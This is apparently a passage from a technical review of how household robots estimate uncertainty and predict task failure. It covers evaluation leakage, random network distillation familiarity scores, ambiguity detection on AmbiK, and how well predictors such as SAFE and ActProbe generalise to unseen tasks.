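The probe may also have been responding partly to progress through the task. If none of the automatic checks found a dropped object, a wrong object or a lack of progress, the study counted the end of the time limit as the moment of failure. In those rollouts, being close to failure means being late in the rollout, so a predictor that used only elapsed time would score well. Mahato and Ren say they can't rule out this kind of signal. They also say the study doesn't show whether the activations contain anything that the camera images don't, or whether OpenVLA uses the information when it chooses its actions.

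A high AUROC didn't make the probe practical as an alarm either, because a robot that stopped at every warning would stop too often. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on clean runs, the probe averaged 3.32 warnings per clean rollout. "Clean" refers only to the images, and the policy often fails with clean images too, so some warnings may have been justified. The threshold was set on the same clean runs used to count the warnings, so the number on new runs could be different.

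Researchers can avoid reusing starting states. In its LIBERO experiments, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) fits its failure detector on nine tasks, using 12 of 20 starting states, and keeps the other eight starting states and a tenth task for testing.

### Choosing settings by looking at the test domain

Tuning an estimator in the test kitchen creates overlap even when the training and test data are separate. Developers might tune the weight on familiarity, the layer of the policy that the estimator reads, or the alarm threshold. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) calls this kind of tuning "oracle" selection and rejects it as a way to compare methods because it requires access to the test domain.

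Part of the gain from picking the best-scoring setting is luck. Suppose ten settings all have a true AUROC of 0.75, and their measured scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest score will be about 0.80 on average, because the largest of ten such errors is typically about one and a half standard deviations. On fresh data, the chosen setting would score 0.75 on average. When settings are tested on the same cases, their errors tend to be in the same direction, so the real bias is usually smaller.

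The rest is a real fit to the test domain that may not hold elsewhere. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for this from image classification, where novelty detectors do much the same job as familiarity scores. The classifier is trained on ten categories of small photographs, and the detector has to flag pictures that belong to none of them. A standard benchmark tunes the detectors on pictures from a collection called TinyImageNet, which also supplies one of the two test sets in the comparison below. The paper's alternative uses only the classifier's own training data, leaving out some of the ten categories and treating them as novel. The paper also tries tuning on random noise.

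| Detector | Adjustable settings | AUROC, tuned on TinyImageNet | AUROC, tuned on the classifier's training data | AUROC, tuned on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.904 |
| ReAct | 1 | 0.871 | 0.875 | 0.871 |
| ASH | 1 | 0.753 | 0.780 | 0.754 |
| VRA | 3 | 0.889 | 0.874 | 0.722 |
| PLF | 7 | 0.897 | 0.868 | 0.837 |

(The last column averages separate figures for the two test sets.)

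Tuning on pictures from one of the test sources, rather than on the classifier's own data, raised the score by 0.015 for VRA and 0.029 for PLF, the two detectors with several settings. The score for KNN, which compares a picture with its nearest neighbours in the training data, hardly changed. ReAct and ASH did slightly better without TinyImageNet. So the advantage was modest, and some detectors didn't benefit. The two approaches also differ in more than their access to the test source, so that access may not explain the whole difference.

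The noise column shows a larger risk. VRA fell to 0.722 when its tuning data looked nothing like the test pictures, although those results varied widely (standard deviation around 0.10). Readers who saw only the 0.889 would not know how much it depended on a good choice of tuning data. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) had already found that the results of two popular detectors depended on which novel images the developers used for tuning.

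Research on image classifiers for new domains suggests the same thing. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that methods with more settings and training tricks can gain more from oracle selection, which uses the test environment to select models, because there is more to adjust. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes an extreme case in which most of the improvement from specialised methods on a test with coloured handwritten digits vanished without oracle selection. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measures possible leakage as the difference in test accuracy between oracle and ordinary selection, and recommends using several test domains because it's harder to fit them all at once.

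Differences of 0.01 to 0.03 matter when the claimed improvement is equally small. Yin and colleagues chose the weight of CURE's familiarity term in their test kitchen, where the term added about 0.026 when converted to AUROC. Mahato and Ren's choice of layer could matter more, since their probe scored 0.952, 0.801 and 0.972 at the three layers they tried. They had no documented rule for choosing the layers, so they report all three and don't present the best one as an independent choice.

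Choosing an alarm threshold on the test data doesn't change AUROC, but it can make the reported rate of false alarms or help requests look better than it will be in another kitchen.

### What if the robot mostly meets known tasks?

A developer could reply that most of this is harmless. Household robots will spend most of their time on a few ordinary tasks, and if the robot usually fails at tasks with drawers, a good estimator should give those tasks a high risk score.

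This reply is largely right for deciding when to ask for help. In the two-task example, the robot succeeds in half of its attempts without help. If a person takes over all ten drawer attempts, the success rate rises to 95%, compared with an average of 75% if the person takes over ten attempts at random. The owner gets that benefit even though the estimator provides no information about individual attempts.

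Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that task-level information was also the more useful kind for coding agents on a limited budget. In one simulation using recorded runs, choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success and their cost solved 162 tasks, while taking them in turn solved 53. In another, adding a monitor that stopped unpromising runs did not improve results. They estimate that such a monitor would need a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 to be worthwhile in that setting, but the early monitors they tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55.

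An estimator can also perform well on known tasks by detecting failures rather than relying on base rates. *WorldGuide* (2026) reports a test on a single two-armed robot task, with 22 successful rollouts and 20 that ran out of time. Simple probes, each scoring only rollouts it hadn't trained on, separated the successes from the failures perfectly. Running out of time is probably an easy failure to spot, and a control that tracked only progress through the task scored 0.972. Still, the probes did detect failures within one task, which could be useful for a robot that performs that task every day.

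The reply depends on the robot meeting its known tasks in roughly the same proportions as in the test. Suppose the owner asks for a Coke 950 times and for the drawer 50 times, with the same success rates as before. The pooled AUROC of the two-number estimator drops from 0.90 to 0.66, because 95 of the 140 failures are now on the Coke task, where the estimator gives every attempt the same score. It reached 0.90 in the test largely because half of all attempts were at the hard task.

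It also assumes that the success rates stay the same. If engineers improve the policy so that it opens drawers nine times out of ten, the estimator will still assign drawers a risk of 0.9. Its pooled AUROC will be 0.50, and the robot will ask for help with a task it can now do.

The reply works less well for the other kinds of overlap. Repeated instructions are a fair test if users choose from a fixed menu of commands, but not if they speak freely. Tuning in the test kitchen is reasonable if the robot will work in that kitchen and the developers measure the result on fresh attempts there. Reused starting states are much harder to defend, because nobody puts the Coke back in exactly the same place, with the same light and clutter around it.

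Base rates also can't show that the estimator can detect when a particular attempt is going wrong or when a request is unfamiliar. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a result for known tasks can weaken on unseen ones. Its failure predictor uses a threshold set to meet two targets: a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of failures caught in time. On known tasks, both targets held in every run for which the method certified a threshold. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of such runs, though this was still far better than the 0% to 21% for the comparison methods.

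## What happens to familiarity and clarity scores when the task is of a new kind?

A familiarity score is meant to flag new kinds of tasks, but it can stay low for a task the robot has never attempted, or rise when someone only rewords an old request. A clarity score can also be wrong, because it may depend on features of its training sentences that have little to do with ambiguity.

### How a new combination can score as familiar

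Random network distillation (RND) measures familiarity by how well one network copies a second, fixed network. A small example shows how it can miss a new task. Three numbers, each 1 or 0, indicate whether a task involves a metal bowl, the microwave and wiping. The fixed network multiplies them by random weights, say 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4, and adds the results. The copying network works the same way, but its weights start at zero.

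The known tasks are moving a metal bowl, (1,0,0), and heating soup in the microwave, (0,1,0). Training brings the copy's first two weights to 0.5 and −0.3. The third weight stays at zero because both known tasks have a 0 in the third position, so that weight never affects the training error.

| Task | Numbers | Fixed network | Copy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the metal bowl (known) | (1,0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
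| Heat soup in the microwave (known) | (0,1,0) | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave (new) | (1,1,0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wipe up the milk (new) | (0,0,1) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The dangerous new task has an error of zero, the same as the training tasks. Only wiping has a nonzero error, because it involves a feature that was absent from training. In this linear version, the error is zero for any task whose vector is a sum of multiples of the training vectors. If the developers added one wiping task to the training set, the error would be zero for every input, including meaningless ones such as (5, −7, 2).

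Real RND networks have nonlinear layers, so a unit can respond to the bowl and the microwave together but to neither alone, and the copy may then be inaccurate for the combination. CURE also gives RND a vector that a language model computes from the whole text, and this vector may already represent a metal bowl in a microwave differently from the two objects separately.

There is some evidence that mixing the inputs helps. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) tested familiarity scores on SmolVLA, a small VLA model, in simulated LIBERO tasks. The scores don't use RND. They compare the policy's internal representation of a situation with its representations of the training demonstrations, and run from near 0 (well covered) to 1 (far from everything in training). A "context score" uses the policy's combined representation of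 the camera images, the instruction and the arm's state, and an "action score" uses the part of the policy that produces movements.

In one test, the policy received an instruction from a different training task, whose objects were missing from the scene. The instruction and the scene were each familiar, but the combination was new. Scores computed from a single input, before the policy had combined it with the others, distinguished these situations from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. The context score reached 0.93 and the action score 1.00. However, this mismatch was obvious, and a new combination of objects that are both present, such as a bowl and a microwave, is subtler.

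A score computed from a long mixed vector can also miss a small change. When Keller and colleagues shifted the arm's reported position by 3 cm, a score based only on the arm's state detected every case. The context score, which starts from 2,888 values, had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. A score could similarly miss one new verb in a text full of familiar objects, though we can't infer from a VLA model how large the effect would be in CURE.

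### How an old task can score as new

Adding one more number to the hand-worked example, for whether the user says "kindly", shows the opposite fault. No training request contains the word, so the copy's fourth weight stays at zero. If the fixed network's fourth weight happens to be −0.9, "kindly move the metal bowl" has an error of 0.9, more than twice the error for wiping up milk.

Keller and colleagues found that small changes in wording could make a task look new. A single typo in a word that didn't name an object gave AUROCs of 0.86 with the context score and 0.97 with the action score. Strong paraphrases gave 0.99 and 1.00, respectively.

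For SmolVLA, those alarms were often justified. The policy succeeded in 79% of attempts with normal inputs, but only 27% when synonyms replaced the object words and 13% with strong paraphrases. A large language model that plans from text could probably handle most of these rewordings, so the same alarms would often be false for such a planner.

Two other results show more directly that unfamiliarity doesn't track task success or the meaning of the request. Mild noise in the camera images raised the score for the wrist camera (AUROC 0.82) with no observed loss of success. When the researchers changed the instruction partway through a task, a paraphrase that kept its meaning looked newer on the two main scores (AUROC 0.97 and 0.95) than adding "do not", which reversed the request (0.83 and 0.78).

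### What this does to CURE's uncertainty value

CURE adds 30 times the RND distance, A_sim, to a term that falls as the success estimate p rises. The following deduction from that formula uses invented scores, and Yin and colleagues did not measure the result.

The term for clarity and expected success, (1 − 0.6·A_amb)·p, stays between 0 and 1, but the familiarity term has no upper limit and exceeds 1 once the distance A_sim exceeds 1/30, or about 0.033. So when the distances of two requests differ by more than 0.033, the one with the larger distance always ranks as riskier, whatever their clarity scores and even if the other is certain to fail.

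| Request | A_amb | p | A_sim | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a Coke, in very odd wording | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 2.85 |
| "Wipe up the milk", if RND finds it unfamiliar | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 2.31 |
| Open a drawer that the robot never manages to open | 0.1 | 0 | 0.005 | 1.15 |
| "Put the metal bowl in the microwave", if RND finds it familiar | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.24 |

The oddly worded request for a Coke ranks first, although it's the easiest of the four. The drawer is the only one with a known record of failure, but it ranks third.

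This may rarely have happened in Yin and colleagues' own tests. They report that weights above 30 added too much noise, which suggests that distances in those tests mostly differed by much less than 0.033. But they chose the weight where familiarity made small corrections to the ranking, and a new kind of task could produce distances outside the range the weight was chosen for.

A developer might accept this. If the robot asks for help whenever U is above 0.5, it asks about all the new requests with large distances, so their order is irrelevant. The owner spends some time answering, but the robot doesn't break any crockery. The order does matter if the owner will answer only a few questions a day, because the robot would then use them on requests with unusual phrasing.

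The bottom row is worse because, when A_sim is this low, U doesn't show that the success network is extrapolating, and the network's estimate could be wrong in either direction. In *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar network that predicts when an image classifier is wrong. It worked on natural photographs of lynxes, but on cartoon lynxes it gave high uncertainty whether the classifier was right or not. They propose a competing method, so they had a reason to look for such a case. For the metal bowl, the same error would happen to give the right warning, but a success network that has learned from many easy tasks with bowls and microwaves may well give a low risk instead.

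### When does RND separate new inputs from known ones?

RND has better theoretical support than the hand-worked example suggests. One common and fairly reliable way to estimate uncertainty is to train a group of networks on the same data from different random starts, called a deep ensemble, and use their disagreement as the score. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for infinitely wide networks, RND's expected squared error equals the ensemble's variance, up to a factor of two. They also show that a specially constructed target network turns the errors into samples from a Bayesian model's uncertainty.

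The proof assumes that networks don't learn new internal features during training, but real networks do. Zanger and colleagues tested the result on small networks, using ten training points and 5,000 test points, each described by three numbers. The gap between RND and the ensemble shrank as the networks grew wider. They leave open whether the result holds for ordinary networks that learn features.

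RND also misses whatever the ensemble it imitates would miss. Linear networks trained on the bowl task and the microwave task will all make the same prediction on the combination, whatever their random starts, because the two training tasks fix both weights that matter. So a proof that RND matches an ensemble is reassuring only for new tasks on which the ensemble's members would make different predictions.

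In practice, results have depended a lot on the details. Much of the argument was in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't experiment. Developers want to penalise actions unlike those in the record, a problem closely related to flagging unfamiliar tasks. Rezaeifar and colleagues (2022) concluded that RND didn't separate known from new actions well enough for this, and suggested that it worked only with images and a limited set of possible actions.

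In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) repeated the main experiment, on a simulated two-legged walker, and got a very different result. RND distinguished the recorded actions from random actions, and from recorded actions with varying amounts of noise added, about as well as an ensemble of 25 networks did.

The only relevant difference Nikulin and colleagues found in the earlier code was that the copying network had two fewer layers than the fixed one. They couldn't confirm that the published results used this setting. A copying network that is too small can't match the fixed one even on known data, so everything looks somewhat new. Nikulin and colleagues also saw the reverse in their own work, where a copying network larger than the fixed one sometimes matched it on unfamiliar inputs too, so new actions looked known.

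RND still performed poorly when used directly as a penalty during training, because the agent couldn't find actions with a low penalty. Changing how the fixed network combined the state with the action solved this problem. It doesn't affect CURE, which only scores finished plans and never has to search for one with a low score.

In *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) partly agree with the critics. They argue that RND often doesn't discriminate well enough and assigns its novelty bonuses inconsistently. They propose copying a distribution of random networks instead of a single one.

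RND's failures in offline reinforcement learning look more like design problems than a basic flaw in the method. But random and noisy actions are probably easier to detect than new arrangements of familiar parts. The walker experiment doesn't include such arrangements, which are what a kitchen robot will meet most often.

In robotics, novelty can be a fairly good guide to failure. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes FAIL-Detect, which monitors a policy during a rollout and needs no recorded failures. RND is one of several scores it can use. The best balanced accuracy, averaged over those scores, was about 76% in simulation, though RND alone may have done better or worse. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on failures and the accuracy on successes, so guessing gives 50%. On average, the detectors also raised the alarm before a successful rollout would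 have finished.

One of the paper's examples shows 150 test rollouts of a single task, called Square, under familiar conditions. Within one task, the known data show what success looks like, so an unfamiliar movement has often gone off course. CURE's RND instead scores a text before the robot moves, and a text can be unfamiliar for many reasons unrelated to failure.

### Why novelty and failure are different targets

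RND does not use the outcomes of its training tasks. Even in Zanger and colleagues' theory, the variance that RND estimates depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. If the robot has tried to open a drawer a hundred times and failed every time, all hundred attempts are still in the training list, so the drawer scores as familiar, and adding more failures makes it score as even more familiar.

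Even a perfect novelty detector can therefore predict failure poorly. If a detector separates 100 known tasks from 100 new ones without error, its AUROC for predicting failure still depends on how much harder the new tasks are.

| Failure rate, known tasks | Failure rate, new tasks | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 40% | 0.62 |
| 20% | 95% | 0.88 |

Keller and colleagues' main experiment was close to the case in the bottom row. At the start, their policy had trained on three of the ten test tasks. It succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts at those and almost always failed at the other seven. The context score's rank correlation with failure across tasks averaged 0.77 over this stage and a later one with more training data, but counting the demonstrations of each task gave 0.82. This familiarity score had in effect estimated how much training data each task had,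 which is useful when nobody has that count, as with a request from a new user.

Within a task, the same scores were much worse at predicting which attempts would fail. At the later stage, the best AUROC was 0.61. Keller and colleagues attribute this partly to chance, since 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting position.

A separate experiment deliberately changed the inputs and compared how detectable each change was with how much it reduced the success rate. The rank correlation was 0.75 to 0.79, so unfamiliarity was informative, but it was a poor guide in some important cases. Among the changes that the action score detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. Some scene changes that it detected only moderately well lowered the success rate by about 40 points.

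The link is probably weaker in CURE because it measures familiarity against the estimator's training data, whereas Keller and colleagues used the policy's. For example, the instruction "Bring me the kombucha" could be new to the estimator but easy for the planner.

### What does a clarity network learn from generated instructions?

Clarity depends on how the instruction fits the scene, but generated training data can make it look like a property of the sentence. In one example from *AmbiK*, the dataset of kitchen requests in clear and ambiguous versions, the scene contains a ceramic mug and a glass mug. The clear version asks the robot to pour the coffee into a ceramic mug, and the ambiguous version says only "a mug". Both versions come with the same list of objects, so only the wording differs.

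Suppose a network trains on many pairs like this and learns the rule that a request is ambiguous if it doesn't name a material. The rule is right for every training pair. The next table shows what happens when the mugs change.

| Mugs in the scene | "Pour it into a mug" | "Pour it into a ceramic mug" |
|---|---|---|
| One ceramic, one glass (as in training) | ambiguous; rule correct | clear; rule correct |
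| One ceramic | clear; rule wrong | clear; rule correct |
| Two different ceramic mugs | ambiguous; rule correct | ambiguous; rule wrong |

Rewording with as few changes as possible is a sensible way to build a test, because it removes most other differences between the two versions. But a network trained on these pairs can most easily tell them apart by the removed words. In *AmbiK*, the ambiguous versions average 21 words and the clear ones 26, so even length helps predict the label. A network that learned to treat short requests as ambiguous would tend to label "Bring me the Coke" ambiguous.

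A language model wrote *AmbiK*'s ambiguous versions from three fixed prompts, and people then checked the results. The checks make the labels more reliable, but they don't remove phrasings that the model repeats across hundreds of requests.

CURE's clarity network also learned from generated data, so it could have the same problem, though there is no direct evidence that it learned such shortcuts. A simple way to test for them would be to keep the sentence the same, change the objects, and see whether the score changes when the correct label does.

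CURE's slower check prompts a language model to list every object and destination that fits. It doesn't use those training data, so it can't pick up shortcuts from them. Its rank correlation in the kitchen (0.433) was no worse than that of the trained network without familiarity. By that measure, training on generated examples brought no advantage, even in a setting that suited such training.

The prompt is limited in a different way because it covers only two kinds of ambiguity. If someone says "add the sauce to the pan" and there is only one sauce and one pan, the check would return 0. But the user may care whether the robot pours the sauce slowly or all at once, and *AmbiK* also counts an unclear manner or order of actions as ambiguity. CURE's developers would have to think of each such kind in advance and rewrite the prompt to cover it.

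### Do clarity methods work on other kinds of ambiguity?

Datasets differ in what they leave unclear and in what the robot should do about it. *AmbiK* compares its dataset with three others. KnowNo, the dataset from Ren and colleagues that CURE uses, has 300 one-step household tasks, and *AmbiK* counts 170 of them as ambiguous. SaGC has 1,639 tasks and includes requests such as "cook something delicious", which the robot can often satisfy without asking. Situated Instruction Following has 480 tasks that leave an object's location unclear, and the robot should work out the location from the surroundings and the person's position.

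*AmbiK* has 1,000 pairs of ambiguous and clear requests. In 42% of the pairs, the ambiguous request depends on the user's preference, so the robot should ask. In another 42.5%, the robot should rely on common sense, for example by using the toaster to toast bread. In the remaining 15.5%, it should rely on safety, for example by choosing a plate that can go in the microwave. Even with a score that perfectly separated ambiguous from clear requests, a robot that asked about every ambiguous one would ask unnecessarily in 58% of them.

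A safety case can be labelled ambiguous in one dataset and clear in another. Ren and colleagues' robot asked whether to microwave the plastic bowl or the metal one. Liang and colleagues' safety tests include the same kind of choice, but label it as clear once the robot takes safety into account. A clarity network trained on one dataset would be wrong on the other, even if the sentence and scene were identical.

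*AmbiK* tested several existing methods on 800 examples, after setting thresholds on 100 others. Besides Ren and colleagues' method, it tested LAP, which also considers whether an action is possible and safe, and LofreeCP, which measures uncertainty by how much a model's repeated answers vary. It also tested a simpler method that prompts the language model to label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain". The table gives the share of pairs in which each method showed more uncertainty about the ambiguous version than the clear one. For the first three methods, more uncertainty means more remaining options.

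| Language model | KnowNo | LAP | LofreeCP | "Certain" or "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

None of these numbers is good, and even the best may mean little. A method that left a random number of options, from one to four, for every request would leave more options for the ambiguous version in 37.5% of pairs. Interpreting 0.44 also requires knowing how often the *clear* version had more. The paper's text states that no method except LofreeCP reached 10%, which contradicts its table.

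Other measures in the same paper support this conclusion. The robot usually asked about almost everything or almost nothing, regardless of the type of request. When requests depended on the user's preference between objects, every method's remaining options overlapped with the right ones by less than 20% on average.

Part of the explanation may be that earlier tests were easier. When *AmbiK* tested Ren and colleagues' method on the original KnowNo tasks with GPT-3.5, the success rate was 79%, in line with the published results. But the robot asked for help in 80% of cases, while by *AmbiK*'s count only 57% of the tasks were ambiguous. If the test cases had the same share of ambiguous tasks, the robot asked unnecessarily about at least half of the clear ones. *AmbiK*'s measures for the two datasets aren't directly comparable, so the drop between them can't be given as a single number.

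The "certain" or "uncertain" prompt is the closest of the four methods to CURE's slower check, and with three of the four language models it distinguished the two versions in at most 4% of pairs. These results make it unsafe to assume that prompting solves the problem of new kinds of ambiguity. All four language models are old by now, though, and a current one may do much better. The results also don't show how CURE's trained network would do, because *AmbiK* tested only methods that prompt a language model.

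## How much accuracy do trained failure predictors lose on tasks they have not seen?

Failure predictors learn from recorded successes and failures, so they predict task failure more directly than familiarity or clarity scores do. But the recordings come from particular tasks, and studies have found different losses in accuracy on other tasks. On new tasks, the two predictors in *SAFE* lost 0.03 to 0.05 of AUROC in simulation and about 0.2 on a real arm. Another team ran the same predictors in simulation and measured a loss of about 0.12.

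### How SAFE scores a rollout

A VLA model's last layer computes a large set of numbers just before the model outputs its next movements. SAFE combines these into one vector for each moment of the rollout, then trains a small network to turn the vectors into a risk score.

SAFE tests two networks. SAFE-MLP scores each vector from 0 to 1 and keeps a running total during the rollout. If the first three vectors score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the total rises from 0.1 to 0.3 to 1.0. SAFE-LSTM keeps a memory of earlier vectors and outputs one score from 0 to 1 at each moment. Both networks have only one or two layers, which should make memorising the training tasks harder.

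The training labels may reduce accuracy on new tasks. Because the developers label only the final outcome, training raises the score at every moment of a failed rollout, including the start, when nothing has gone wrong yet. The network can fit those early moments only by learning which tasks and starting scenes tend to end badly. In one LIBERO test, SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of the failures after only the first timestep. Its developers present this as early warning, but it may partly reflect knowledge of which scenes were difficult. That knowledge wouldn't help with a new task such as wiping up milk if the training tasks all involved cans and drawers.

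To measure performance on new tasks, the developers withheld some tasks at random:

- On LIBERO, they withheld three of ten tasks, with 50 rollouts each.
- On SimplerEnv, which simulates scenes from real robot datasets, they withheld one of four tasks for each of two robots, with 100 rollouts per task. They left out picking up a Coke can altogether because the policy succeeded 98% of the time.
- On the real arm, they withheld three of 13 tasks, with 60 rollouts each.

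They repeated this with different withheld tasks, three times in simulation and five times on the arm. They chose settings such as the learning rate using only the seen tasks. This is good practice, but it slightly inflates accuracy on the seen tasks, because they picked the settings that scored best on those rollouts. This may explain a small part of any gap between seen and unseen results.

LIBERO's simulator stops a successful rollout early but lets a failed one run to the time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed time would separate successes from failures perfectly. The developers therefore scored each rollout only up to the length of the shortest rollout of the same task.

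### Seen and unseen results side by side

Two later papers also compare seen and unseen tasks, but with other measures. *ActProbe* reports AUROC using only the first quarter of each rollout. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 0.5 and the result depends on the alarm threshold as well as the scores.

The table includes some simpler scores for comparison. The Mahalanobis score measures whether a vector lies closer to vectors from recorded failures or from recorded successes. For RND, *SAFE* trains two copying networks, one on successes and one on failures, and compares their errors, whereas Liu and colleagues trained RND on successes only. Many policies plan several movements ahead and replan before finishing them. STAC-Single measures how much the new plan differs from the old one where they overlap, and it doesn't learn from rollouts. FIPER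 combines a novelty score for the camera images with a measure of how uncertain the policy's actions are.

| Measure and test | Predictor | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, average over simulated tests | SAFE-MLP | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| | SAFE-LSTM | 0.823 | 0.770 |
| | RND | 0.746 | 0.660 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0.803 | 0.675 |
| | STAC-Single | 0.742 | 0.737 |
| AUROC, real arm | SAFE-MLP | 0.868 | 0.642 |
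| | SAFE-LSTM | 0.773 | 0.587 |
| | RND | 0.620 | 0.458 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0.755 | 0.539 |
| | STAC-Single | 0.452 | 0.380 |
| AUROC, first quarter of rollout, π0 policy on LIBERO | SAFE-MLP | 0.773 | 0.589 |
| | SAFE-LSTM | 0.782 | 0.592 |
| | ActProbe | 0.801 | 0.714 |
| | STAC-Single | 0.653 | 0.652 |
| Balanced accuracy, OpenVLA policy on LIBERO | ReAP | 0.770 | 0.677 |
| | SAFE-MLP | 0.687 | 0.653 |
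| | RND | 0.715 | 0.661 |
| | FIPER | 0.808 | 0.600 |

The first two groups come from *SAFE*, the first-quarter figures from *ActProbe*, and the balanced accuracies from Liu and colleagues. Figures are comparable only within a group. For example, an AUROC of 0.78 and a balanced accuracy of 0.68 could describe the same predictor.

### Are the unseen tasks just harder?

If failures on the withheld tasks were harder to recognise, AUROC would fall even for a predictor that generalised perfectly. STAC-Single helps to check for this because it was not trained on any task, so a fall in its AUROC can come only from the tasks themselves or from chance.

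STAC-Single doesn't work with OpenVLA, which plans one movement at a time, so its average covers only three of the four simulated tests. In those three, its AUROC fell by less than 0.01 on unseen tasks, while SAFE-MLP's fell from 0.844 to 0.795. If harder tasks affect both scores equally, about 0.04 of SAFE-MLP's loss comes from failing to generalise. That assumption is rough, but other scores that need no training also changed little. For example, the AUROC for variation among ten sampled actions went from 0.713 to 0.708.

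A loss of 0.04 is small compared with the variation between splits. In those three tests, SAFE-MLP's results on unseen tasks had standard deviations between 0.06 and 0.12, each calculated from only three splits. The simulations therefore show that SAFE-MLP kept most of its accuracy, but they don't measure the loss precisely.

The simpler scores that use recorded rollouts did worse. On SimplerEnv, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell from 0.884 on seen tasks to 0.528 on unseen ones, with a standard deviation of 0.32 across three splits. With that much variation, at least one split must have been far below 0.5, which means the score tended to rate successes as riskier than failures.

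SimplerEnv also has only one withheld task per robot, so the unseen AUROC compares attempts at the same task, whereas the seen AUROC pools attempts at three tasks. Suppose the seen tasks are putting a carrot on a plate, stacking cubes and putting an eggplant in a basket, which the policy completed in 44%, 43% and 88% of attempts. A score that depended only on the task would have an AUROC of 0.71 on those three together, but 0.50 on any single withheld task. Some of the loss on SimplerEnv may therefore occur because distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones no longer raises the AUROC. Comparing with STAC-Single can't correct for this because STAC-Single never learned the tasks' success rates.

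The LIBERO results in *SAFE* have a more serious limit. The policies had already learned the withheld tasks, which were new only to the failure predictor. When a trained policy handles a pot that wasn't in the predictor's training data, the policy's activations may still follow patterns that the predictor learned from other tasks. There is much less reason to expect this when the robot attempts something it was never trained to do, such as wiping, and the LIBERO results aren't evidence about that case.

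### A much larger loss on the real arm

On the real arm, SAFE-MLP's AUROC fell from 0.868 on seen tasks to 0.642 on unseen ones. Given a random pair of one failed and one successful rollout, it rated the successful one as more likely to fail about 13% of the time on seen tasks and about 36% of the time on unseen ones. It still did better on unseen tasks than every other method in the comparison.

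Each task had 30 successes and 30 failures, so knowing the task would barely help predict failure. Knowledge of which tasks are hard therefore can't explain this drop in accuracy. The predictor must have learned what success and failure look like in particular tasks, and much of that didn't apply to others.

The withheld tasks may have been somewhat harder, since STAC-Single lost 0.07 on them and four scores based on the policy's own probabilities each lost about 0.05. But most of these scores were close to 0.5 even on seen tasks, so they had little accuracy to lose and are a poor guide to difficulty. Subtracting the full 0.07 to allow for difficulty would still leave SAFE-MLP with a loss of about 0.15.

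SAFE suggests that one reason is the greater variety of the real tasks, which included closing a door, pressing a button and unfolding a cloth. Failures at these tasks look quite different from one another. Another possible reason is that SAFE's developers hadn't collected demonstrations of these tasks for the policy, so its activations may have been less regular. The change from simulation to a real camera and arm may also have contributed. The experiment can't separate these causes, but it is closer to a household robot's situation than the LIBERO tests are, so its result deserves more weight for a request like wiping up milk.

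### Do movements carry over better than activations?

The predictor in *ActProbe* takes its two main inputs from the planned movements and doesn't use the policy's activations. One input is the disagreement between successive plans, as in STAC-Single. Suppose the old plan moves the gripper 3 mm forward in each of two steps, and the new plan for the same steps moves it 3 mm forward and then 1 mm back. The differences are 0 and 4 mm, and their mean square is 8 mm². The other input is the overall size of the planned movements, because large corrections often come before a failure. The predictor also receives the elapsed time and an embedding of the instruction.

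Four tests of ActProbe withheld tasks from training, two on LIBERO and two on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks. On average, ActProbe's first-quarter AUROC fell from 0.760 on seen tasks to 0.738 on withheld ones. SAFE-MLP fell from 0.765 to 0.648, and SAFE-LSTM from 0.749 to 0.624. STAC-Single rose slightly in the three tests where it applied, from 0.671 to 0.683, so SAFE's losses are probably not due to the withheld tasks being harder. ActProbe and STAC-Single probably generalise well for the same reason, which is that a policy that keeps changing its plan is likely to fail whatever the task.

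The loss also depends on the policy. On RoboCasa, SAFE-MLP lost 0.13 with a policy called GR00T but only 0.03 with one called π0.5.

The first-quarter measure might favour ActProbe. If it covers the first quarter of each rollout's actual length, failed rollouts contribute more time steps than successful ones because they run longer. A predictor that used only elapsed time could then tell them apart, on new tasks as well as old ones. SAFE-MLP could benefit too, because its score grows with time, but ActProbe receives the time directly. *SAFE* avoids this problem by cutting all rollouts of a task to the same length.

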